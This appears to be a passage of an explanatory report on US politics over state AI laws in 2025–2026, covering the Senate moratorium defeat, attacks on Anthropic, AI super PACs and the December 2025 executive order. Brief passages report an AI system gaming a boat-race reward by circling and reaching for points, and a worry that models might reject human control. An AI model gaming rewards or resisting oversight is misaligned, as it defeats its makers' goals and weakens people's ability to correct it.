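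### AI safety groups and Anthropic

Transformer, a newsletter on AI politics, gave AI safety groups "a lot of credit" for the defeat. It named LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and wrote that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. LawAI's analysis is the clearest example of their influence, because within hours of the deal's announcement it gave her a specific reason to distrust the deal.

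In public, these groups focused on families and artists. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Common Sense Media among the lead signatories of a letter from about 140 organizations opposing the compromise. The letter asked senators to protect children, creators and "Americans from all backgrounds". The exception was the Alliance for Secure AI, which planned advertisements about rogue AI.

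Anthropic made its opposition public in early June, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized the moratorium in a New York Times op-ed. He was an unusual ally for the states because he ran a company they wanted to regulate. His influence on the outcome is unclear. Accounts of the final weekend by Transformer, the Associated Press and Axios do not mention Anthropic.

Mowshowitz, who worries mostly about extinction, wrote that the opposition seemed to have "essentially nothing to do" with his concerns, although he assumed those concerns had some influence in the background. He overlooked Greene, who had said in early June that she would not vote for "the development of Skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the *Terminator* films, in which a computer system turns on humanity.

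### Could the doomer label have reached this coalition?

The "doomer" label fit a few opponents besides Mark Beall, since LawAI and the Alliance for Secure AI also work on the risks of advanced AI. But LawAI's point about the compromise was a reading of a published sentence, so Blackburn's staff could check it themselves, regardless of who had made it.

The "doomer" label was implausible for most of the moratorium's other opponents, because Sacks had described doomers as a left-wing network hostile to Trump. Sanders had worked for Trump, Bannon had run his 2016 campaign, and Davis was texting Trump to advise him to stay neutral. Hawley's warning about jobs resembled what Sacks had called "this doomer story" in May, but the label would have helped Hawley with voters who feared losing their jobs.

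Transformer suspected that the people labeled "doomers" could not have stopped a moratorium that covered only laws about extreme risks, like California's SB 1047. Blackburn's conduct supports this, since the compromise she accepted on Sunday made no exception for frontier safety laws and would have blocked the RAISE Act for five years. But Hawley, Paul and Johnson had not joined her deal, and nobody tested whether they would have backed a narrower ban. Cruz had chosen a ban broad enough to bring songwriters and dockworkers into the fight, though they had no stake in frontier models.

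### What the polls asked

Groups on both sides published polls, and the results depended heavily on the question. Toscano and Bailey asked about the moratorium most directly in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*, a poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the moratorium. Common Sense Media, another opponent, published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. On the other side, TechNet, a technology trade association, published its *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025).

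| Sponsor and pollster | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, YouGov | 763 people who voted in 2024, June 18 | Support or oppose legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 18% support, 55% oppose, 27% not sure |
| Common Sense Media, Echelon Insights | 1,022 voters, May | Preempting state AI regulation for ten years through the budget bill | 59% oppose |
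| Common Sense Media, Echelon Insights | Same poll | Whether Congress should leave state AI and technology rules alone because a ban could weaken protections for children online | 70% agree |
| TechNet, Morning Consult | 2,065 registered voters, June 3–4 | One national policy on AI development or separate state ones, after "learning about" the laws | 76% national, 24% state |

TechNet asked respondents about a national policy in place of state ones, whereas Congress was proposing to suspend the state laws without a national policy. A voter could easily have preferred one national policy and still opposed the moratorium. The percentages for the two answers add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they were unsure.

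The wording of Common Sense Media's poll favored opponents of the moratorium. In the poll, 59% opposed the budget provision, but 70% agreed with a statement that gave a reason involving children. According to Public Citizen's summary of the same poll, 81% agreed with a statement about states protecting children's safety and privacy. Asking about the budget bill may also have added some opponents, since people can dislike putting a policy in an unrelated bill without disliking the policy.

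The Institute for Family Studies asked the fairest question, though it used the slightly hostile verb "block" and gave no argument for the ban. Trump voters opposed the moratorium by 44% to 23%, with a third unsure. Republicans opposed it by a similar margin in the other poll, 50% to 31%. Most Republican voters who had an opinion were therefore probably against it, but many had presumably first heard of it from the pollster. When the institute asked again in the autumn about a version in the defense bill, 57% were opposed and 19% were in favor.

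### Explanations of the defeat

Concern for children and artists best explains the timing. Blackburn accepted the deal when she thought it protected them and left when she learned that it probably did not. Her statement said that states must remain free to act until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation", such as her own bill on children's safety, so she was not defending states' rights as a principle. Paxton also wanted some federal rules. Both objected that Congress was stopping the states from acting without setting rules itself.

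Federalism mattered more to the governors, attorneys general and legislators. It probably mattered to the senators too, because Republican governors gave them a respectable reason to vote against a provision the White House supported.

Adam Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium, called conservative hostility to Big Tech "the differentiating factor". Bannon's and Davis's language supports this explanation. But it was also convenient for Thierer, because it blamed the defeat on people's feelings about a few companies rather than on the moratorium itself.

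Alvarez blamed drafting and procedure, and wrote that the vote did not mean almost all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws. The Byrd rule forced Cruz to tie the moratorium to broadband money, which alarmed rural states and kept the text changing until the last day. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) said the link to broadband "backfired". But the budget bill was also the moratorium's best chance, because an ordinary bill would have needed 60 votes and Cruz could not be sure of 50.

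The July 4 deadline for the bill may also have contributed to the moratorium's removal. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, suggested that the administration was willing to drop the moratorium to pass the rest of the bill on time (Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs In on the AI Moratorium Defeat*).

Outsiders cannot tell which pressure changed Blackburn's mind, because LawAI's analysis, the calls from Bannon and Davis, and the protests from child-safety groups and songwriters all arrived within about a day. Trump's role is equally unclear. Cruz said the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", while Davis said he had urged Trump to stay neutral. Two days before the deal collapsed, Cruz predicted that few Republicans would be "eager to defy President Trump". But according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), Trump never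 publicly said anything specific about the moratorium, so Republicans could vote against it without openly defying him.

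## How did "doomer" turn into "regulatory capture" after the defeat?

After the Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, David Sacks aimed more of his criticism at Anthropic and changed his accusation. In May he had described people who were sincerely but wrongly afraid of AI. In October he accused the company of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. Ted Cruz had said much the same about unnamed AI companies in 2024, and Chamath Palihapitiya had hinted at it on the All-In podcast. Sacks also kept the older charge, and within a month of attacking Anthropic he was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI.

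### Leading the Future

In late August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC network. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* that the other supporters included the AI company Perplexity, the investor Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The founders modeled the network on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. They chose one leader from each party: Josh Vlasto, who had worked for the Democrat Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who had worked for the Republican Mitt Romney.

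Vlasto and Moffatt told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" wanted to slow down AI, keep American workers from benefiting and "erect a patchwork of regulation". They combined Sacks's story of organized opponents with the trade groups' complaint about differing state laws, but left out extinction, effective altruism and the word "doomer". They named no one, so nobody could check the claim. A large coalition had just defeated the moratorium, but it included seventeen Republican governors, and many members wanted to protect children or musicians and had no wish to slow AI down.

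### Jack Clark's essay

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a talk that autumn at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and published the text on October 13 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He recalled being afraid, as a child, of shapes in his dark bedroom that turned out to be clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, the creature is still there when the light goes on. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

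Clark gave several reasons for being "deeply afraid". Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as if it knew it was a tool. AI systems also pursue goals that their makers did not intend. His example was a program he had worked with at OpenAI in 2016, which was supposed to win a boat race but instead drove in circles, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because that scored more points. AI was also starting to write parts of the software used to build its successors. Clark said his argument did not depend on whether the systems were conscious. He was optimistic that people could make AI work for them, but did not think success was certain.

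Clark's policy proposals were mild. He wanted AI companies to listen more to the public, and he urged people to force the companies to publish data on jobs, mental health, child safety and misaligned systems. He did not ask for licenses or a pause, and did not mention state laws. But a suspicious reader could have quoted his prediction that there would "surely be some crisis" and his statement that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

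Clark also attacked his opponents' motives, saying some people were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was just a tool. He did not say who they were, so his claim was no easier to check than the one about a "vast force".

Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and that his company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

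The claim that Anthropic was responsible for the state laws was wrong. Many of the state bills were about subjects such as fake sexual images, and Colorado had passed its act in 2024. Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, but a year earlier it had declined to endorse SB 1047, a stricter bill in the same state.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and broadened the target again. He wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex", traditionally allied with the left, was angry about its lost influence and wanted to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. His claim about anger is speculation, but the California effect he describes is real. Adam Thierer had also pointed out that companies follow California's rules nationwide.

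The argument soon became personal. Reid Hoffman, a Democratic donor whose venture firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks also denied that he was singling out Anthropic, and pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use.

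### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei answered on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect startups, and that Anthropic had tens of thousands of startups as customers. He said he preferred a national standard but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal rule.

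Most of this could be checked, and SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue directly contradicts the claim that Anthropic had used the bill to hurt startups. The exemption did not cover Anthropic, whose revenue Amodei put at a rate of $7 billion a year.

Amodei spent much of the statement showing that Anthropic was on the administration's side. He praised Vice President J.D. Vance, listed a $200 million defense agreement, and argued that selling advanced chips to China was a bigger threat to America's lead than a state law covering only the largest companies. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most competitors' models. In December he met officials in Washington, a trip Semafor covered under the headline *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair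 tour in DC*.

### "Woke AI" and the fifty states

Sacks made a different objection to the state laws on the All-In podcast after California passed SB 53. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, he said the California law wasn't bad by itself, but 50 states might each require their own reports on their own deadlines. He thought that could be worse than the European Union's single set of rules.

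He was much harsher about Colorado's law. The only way he saw to comply was to "build in a new DEI layer" that stopped models from giving answers with unequal effects on protected groups. "So, we're back to woke AI again," he said. He feared that without a federal standard, Democratic states would set the rules for everyone.

Asked about it in these terms, Sacks said that state lawmakers in both parties had passed the laws because they felt they had to "do something on AI" although "no one's really sure what that something should be exactly". If so, the laws probably did not come from a scheme, and Anthropic was not principally responsible for them. The law Anthropic had supported was also the one Sacks considered tolerable.

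Sacks also said that the moratorium had failed because Republicans were unwilling to look like allies of Big Tech, which he accused of censoring them during the Covid pandemic. He did not blame doomers. Thierer had given the same reason for the failure.

On November 3 Andreessen Horowitz released a podcast episode in which its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, interviewed Sacks. The summary of the episode, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), describes it as covering "the regulatory capture playbook being pushed by certain AI companies" and does not mention doomers. By then the firm was also trying to influence AI rules, having helped start a $100 million campaign to elect politicians who shared its views on regulation.

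### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

A few days later, Sacks wrote about the donors again in a post about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He said that "propaganda money" had paid for a global campaign of warnings about "Godlike" AI and had reshaped American opinion, Roytburg reported. His source, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, had concluded that the groups were a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one.

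Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its view that AI posed unprecedented risks, and that much of its work rested on a belief that technology had greatly improved people's lives. This answered the charge that it opposed progress, but the quoted reply did not address whether its grants had changed public opinion.

As evidence for that, Sacks cited the poll that had found far more optimism about AI in China than in the United States. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) attributes the figures to research that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence published in 2025. Sacks cited them again at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he said that optimism about AI was "a lot lower" in Western countries generally.

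That remark weakens his explanation. If American donors had manufactured the distrust, Americans should be clearly gloomier than people in similar countries where the donors spent less. A gap between China and the West as a whole could have many other causes, including China's faster recent growth and its government's control of the news. To support his claim, Sacks would need surveys showing that opinion worsened as the groups' spending rose, or that people became more hostile to AI after seeing the groups' campaigns, but he offered none.

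At Davos he also warned of "1,200 different AI laws in the states". That is roughly how many bills state lawmakers introduced in 2025. They enacted almost 150.

### Can the same people be doomers and schemers?

Calling someone a "doomer" means accusing them of believing mistaken warnings about AI, while "regulatory capture" is the charge that a company wants rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, whether or not it believes the warnings.

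A company can sincerely fear AI and also seek regulation that helps its business. Economists who study regulation talk about "bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers who sincerely supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales and the smugglers who profited from them. One company can play both parts, because people find it easy to believe in a danger when the remedy would also help their business. Sacks had said in May that people at Anthropic "believe it all the time". If he still thought so in October, he could consistently accuse the company of regulatory capture, but not of fear-mongering in the sense of spreading a fear it did not share.

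Each accusation needs its own evidence. The sincerity of Anthropic's leaders would show in what they say in private and what they give up. Clark described early-morning calls in which he told Amodei, "I am worried that you continue to be right", but we have only his word for this. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, but the refusal also helps the company politically in Washington. The company also keeps building the technology it warns about, which counts against its leaders' sincerity. They argue that less careful firms would build it anyway, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether that is their real reason or an excuse.

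Showing that they are *mistaken* requires evidence about AI, and no fact about Anthropic's motives or donors provides it.

Whether a rule amounts to regulatory capture depends on who would bear its cost. SB 53 is a poor example because it spared small firms, and Anthropic and its chief competitors were already publishing safety protocols in some form. Some later proposals fit better. In 2026 Sacks objected to a new body that would test and approve models before release, which could well favor companies with large compliance staffs. Wilcox (2026), in the hostile opinion article *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, says that Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones. Whether it would actually gain depends on exemptions and thresholds, so the text of a rule matters more here than any speech.

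Wilcox combines all the accusations, describing Anthropic as a firm with a "bizarre, left-wing ideology" that issues "sci-fi warnings" and rigs rules for profit. He never says whether its leaders believe the warnings.

People in the AI safety movement have drawn the distinction more sharply than its critics. In November 2026, around the time of Anthropic's stock market debut, some of them published the "MisAnthropic Statement", which accused the company of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* lists Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, among the signatories. The Dossier, which despises both sides, concluded that "doomers" had split into a camp that trusts Anthropic and another that wants to stop the race.

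Sacks had described Anthropic and these groups as a single network in May 2025. By the end of 2026, some of the people who best fit the word "doomer" were making accusations against Anthropic similar to his.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, in November 2025. Bores, a New York State Assembly member and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. The super PAC hoped to make an example of him, as Fairshake had done with Brown. He was the only candidate it had opposed by June 2026, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

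In the advertisements Transformer described, the super PAC attacked him for having worked at Palantir, accepting donations from its employees and receiving support from rival super PACs, but did not call him a doomer. Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's supporters, had co-founded Palantir. These attacks suggest that the super PAC's strategists expected Democratic primary voters to dislike Palantir more than they disliked AI regulation.

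The attack drew much more money to Bores's side than Leading the Future spent against him:

| Spender | Side | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Perplexity and others |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | More than $13 million | Public First, a network that Anthropic indirectly funds |
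| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million | Bloomberg, the former mayor |

Bores lost the June 23 primary to Lasher, another Assembly member, by 39% to 35% with most votes counted. CBS News projected the result in *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*.

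The day before, Piper (2026) had argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the Fairshake strategy worked because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so Fairshake could spend $40 million against Brown without provoking a public argument about its business. She wrote that Americans were starting to care intensely about AI and that Bores had gained support under attack.

His defeat does not prove her wrong, but neither side can claim much from the result. On the betting market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when the super PAC entered the race to 31% on the eve of the vote, while Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%. Bores trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April. Lasher also had the support of Governor Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, as well as Bloomberg's money. Transformer concluded that nobody could separate the effect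 of the AI money from that of the other factors. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

The race changed the argument about funding. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz could reply to Sacks that the technology industry spent far more on politics than people worried about catastrophe. In this one district the safety side spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, and much of that money came from a network tied to an AI company. Sacks's description of the advocates as well funded was more accurate by then than when he first made it, partly because his allies had provoked the spending.

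### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future was still well funded, with $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and more than $51 million on hand in April, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs changed tactics as criticism came from both parties. After the New York primary, Vlasto promised "strong and smart guardrails" to protect children. In September Moffatt spoke of protecting "workers, families, and communities", and neither man repeated the line about a vast force.

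That month Brockman withdrew another $25 million he had planned to give, according to New York Times reporting cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

In November the super PAC supported dozens of winners from both parties, most of whom were expected to win. It lost most of its competitive races. Its biggest loss was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who got 46.5% of the vote after the network's Republican arm spent over $2 million to help her. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana each lost a House race after receiving more than $500,000 in support. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, had spent over $1 million each against Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles who also lost.

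Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, but that goes too far. The losers Stan counted were Republicans, and Republicans lost all over the country that day. Their defeats show that the money could not save candidates in a bad year for their party, but they are weak evidence about AI. An exit poll is better evidence, with 56% of voters calling AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The question combined two subjects, and some of those voters may have cared only about a data center near their homes, but the result fits Piper's view that AI had become too important to voters for the Fairshake strategy to work.

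### Sacks after the White House

Sacks stopped being Trump's AI and crypto czar in March 2026. He announced it on Bloomberg Television on March 26 (Reuters, *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*, in The Straits Times), and an administration official confirmed it to Mitchell (2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*) the same day. He had been a special government employee, limited to 130 days of work in any 12 months, but had stayed in the job for over a year because his workdays were not consecutive.

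Later descriptions of him vary because he kept a role as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations. As late as September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him a "top Trump adviser on AI", which fairly described his influence, though he no longer held the czar's post.

Sacks continued to attack Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on national security grounds, and the company blocked everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship. Sacks defended the government and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). This was an awkward position for him, since he had spent a year warning that officials would use safety as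 an excuse to control AI. National security is a narrower ground than safety in general, but the government had still taken commercial models away from their users.

In August Sacks criticized proposals for a national body to test AI models before release. He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted long waits, an advantage for China and "pure regulatory capture". He said Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind it, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). On X he wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself considered it "too powerful to centralize". This was a better argument than the one about fear-mongering because it addressed what the body would do.

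Sacks was reacting on X to a long post in which Amodei answered criticism that the investor Gavin Baker had made on the All-In podcast. Amodei had written that regulation can entrench large companies or restrain them, depending on its content, and that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and favored smaller ones. He denied that warnings like his had turned the public against AI. He called the problem "a crisis of trust" and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, mostly sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is imperfect because restaurants do not need a national agency to approve each new dish.

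In September, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he also asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need permission, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and a common rule would remove that disadvantage.

After Democrats won Congress in November, Sacks predicted on the All-In podcast that they would create a federal department to approve frontier models and use it to suppress dissent. He said the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence". His forecast left out two Republicans, John Thune and Ted Cruz. Freedom Bunker, which is sympathetic to Sacks, noted that they had already been negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to let the government block unsafe models.

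By December 1, Sacks's supporters were sharing clips in which he raised a new worry. He said his "biggest worry" was a company training a superintelligence "to think of itself as a new species", free to reject human instructions, and called this "a recipe for Frankenstein". Clark had warned in 2025 of a creature that people had made and did not understand, and Sacks had called that fear-mongering. Sacks now feared something similar, but he blamed Anthropic's choices, whereas Clark had blamed the nature of the technology. As evidence, he said that Claude stresses its independence from human control when asked to revise its constitution, the document Anthropic uses to train it. But in the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight.

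## What did the White House orders of November and December 2025 say?

About five weeks after David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, much the same charge appeared in a draft executive order against state AI laws. The White House removed it before Trump signed the final version on December 11. Officials kept nearly all of the draft's measures against the states, but now justified them by citing the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules, political bias in AI models and the burden on trade between states. By late November 2026, the order had not led to any court rulings. Two months earlier, Ted Cruz had been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models.

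### The leaked draft

The six-page draft, dated November 19, was titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy." Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) described a copy that day, though DLA Piper dates the leak to November 20. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* was the first article to print the full text.

The drafters singled out two state laws. They called California's SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and wrote that it rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might "pose significant catastrophic risk". They warned that Colorado's AI Act might force developers to build DEI into their models and make them "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. They blamed both laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", as the transcript in *Rumored Trump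 EO* shows.

The wording closely follows Sacks's October attack on Anthropic, so the drafters very probably took the phrase from him. It is unknown whether he wrote the passage. Axios reported that he was involved in most of the agency work the draft called for, but that work was to carry out the order, so it doesn't show that he helped write it. The drafters named no company and applied the charge to Colorado's law as well as California's.

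Dismissing catastrophic risk would also have been a change of policy. Bullock wrote that the White House had seemed to take such risks "quite seriously" in its AI Action Plan that July.

### The defense bill and the pause

While the draft circulated, House Republican leaders were trying to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this military policy bill every year, so lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump had supported the idea on November 18, when he demanded "one Federal Standard" and warned of "Woke AI" and of China catching up. On November 20 Republicans began what LawAI called a last-minute attempt to insert the provision, but they did not publish its wording. A compromise in July had collapsed over the wording of its exemptions, and this time opponents could not see whether the provision had any.

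The White House then put the order on hold, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* (2025). Republican leaders had asked Trump to wait while they worked on the defense bill, according to a news report that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted.

The objections came from Trump's own party as well as from Democrats. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* names Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene as Republican opponents. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters on December 2 that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that Republicans were still looking for another. Senator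 Josh Hawley called the preemption measure "a terrible provision" that "should remain OUT". Late on December 7, negotiators released the final text of the bill without it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that the loss might hurt the industry more than the 99–1 vote in July.

Trump announced the next day that he would sign an order. Sacks explained the policy in an X post headed "One Rulebook for AI" and answered objections to it. He wrote that general state laws protecting children online would survive, that no town would have to accept a data center it did not want, and that copyright was already a federal matter. He also argued that the threat of censorship came from Democratic states and that only the federal government could stop them.

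Three of Sacks's four subjects match the groups Marsha Blackburn had named when she abandoned the moratorium. He was answering the people who had defeated the moratorium, and they were not doomers. His promise about children was narrower than it sounded, because a state could keep a general law against showing children sexual material but not necessarily a law written specifically for AI chatbots, the kind many of the parents wanted.

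### What the White House changed

Trump signed the order on December 11 with Cruz and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the Oval Office, as a photograph in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) shows. The signed text is in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The main differences are these:

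| Subject | Draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame for state laws | Proponents of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | Dropped |
| Catastrophic risk | A "purely speculative suspicion" | Dropped |
| California's SB 53 | "Complex and burdensome" | Dropped |
| Colorado's AI Act | May force models to "embed DEI" and "produce false results" | Softened: "ideological bias" replaces DEI, but "false results" stays |
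| Number of state bills | More than 1,000 | Dropped |
| Patchwork argument | The "most restrictive states" will dictate national policy | Kept, with a new emphasis on start-ups |
| State laws that regulate beyond the state's borders | Only a ground for lawsuits | Also a main reason for the order |
| Which laws the Justice Department should attack | "State AI laws" | State AI laws "inconsistent with" a lightly regulated national framework |
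| Children, copyright, communities, censorship | Not mentioned | A national law should deal with all four |
| Laws that the proposed federal bill must leave alone | None | Child safety, data centers, the states' own use of AI, and "other topics" |

The four new subjects in the order are the four in Sacks's post. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) attributes the exemptions to "intense pressure" from Republican-controlled states such as Florida. These exemptions limit only the bill that the White House was to propose to Congress, so, as Bullock pointed out, officials could still sue a state over a child-safety law or withhold its grants.

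Bullock thought the deletion of SB 53 made a federal attack on that law "merely probable" instead of "virtually certain". DLA Piper also noticed that Colorado's law was now the only one mentioned in the text.

### Why did the White House drop the charge?

No official has explained the deletion. One possible reason is legal caution. The Justice Department would have to show a court that a state law burdened interstate trade or conflicted with federal rules, and proving that the law's supporters were frightened or scheming would not help its case. Legal caution would also explain why officials moved the point about interstate trade into the opening section.

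But legal caution does not explain all the deletions. On the day of the signing the White House also published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which has no legal force. It restored several of the deleted passages, including the mention of 1,000 bills, the warning about the "most restrictive States" and the criticism of California, but not those on regulatory capture and catastrophic risk. The draft had criticized California for being too afraid of disaster. The fact sheet instead said the state was considering making companies "censor outputs and insert left-wing ideology", which SB 53 does not require.

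The more likely reason is political. Trump had based his case in November on DEI, China and the cost of 50 sets of rules, and the fact sheet quotes him at length. The Republicans he still had to win over were worried about children and states' rights, and a story about Anthropic would not have addressed those concerns. Some also feared AI itself. Greene had compared it to Skynet in June, so calling such fears speculative could have lost him support.

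The industry also made a public case for preemption based on money. In November the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the association's economist chose the assumptions himself. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of preemption's effects, though it indicates what the industry wanted to talk about.

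The draft's charge that California had passed a burdensome reporting law out of fear also fit badly with its instruction to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models.

### The order's machinery and what came of it

The order works through federal agencies, and most of its steps depend on a list of offending state laws. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* described each step as an attempt to achieve results Congress had not authorized.

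**Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The main legal argument was the commerce clause claim that Andreessen Horowitz had made in September. Supporters of that argument prefer a 1970 Supreme Court case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, to the 2023 case about pork. In *Pike* the court struck down an Arizona order that made a grower pack cantaloupes inside the state, and said a law could fall if its burden on trade was "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock replied that the court had expressly distinguished *Pike* from cases about safety laws. In his view, Andreessen Horowitz's claim that New York's RAISE Act would bring little safety is a policy judgment that courts should leave to legislators.

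The task force could also argue that existing federal rules already override a state law, but this argument is weak while there are so few federal rules on AI. Bullock added that companies could bring such a case without the government's help, and in December 2025 he knew of none that had challenged the best-known state laws this way.

Elon Musk's company xAI later sued over Colorado's act, and the task force joined the case, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026). Colorado's legislature replaced the act before any court had ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on May 14, 2026. It relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or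 Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. This is the closest the order has come to a victory, but the lawsuits may only have hastened the change, since Polis had criticized the act and supported preemption to get rid of it.

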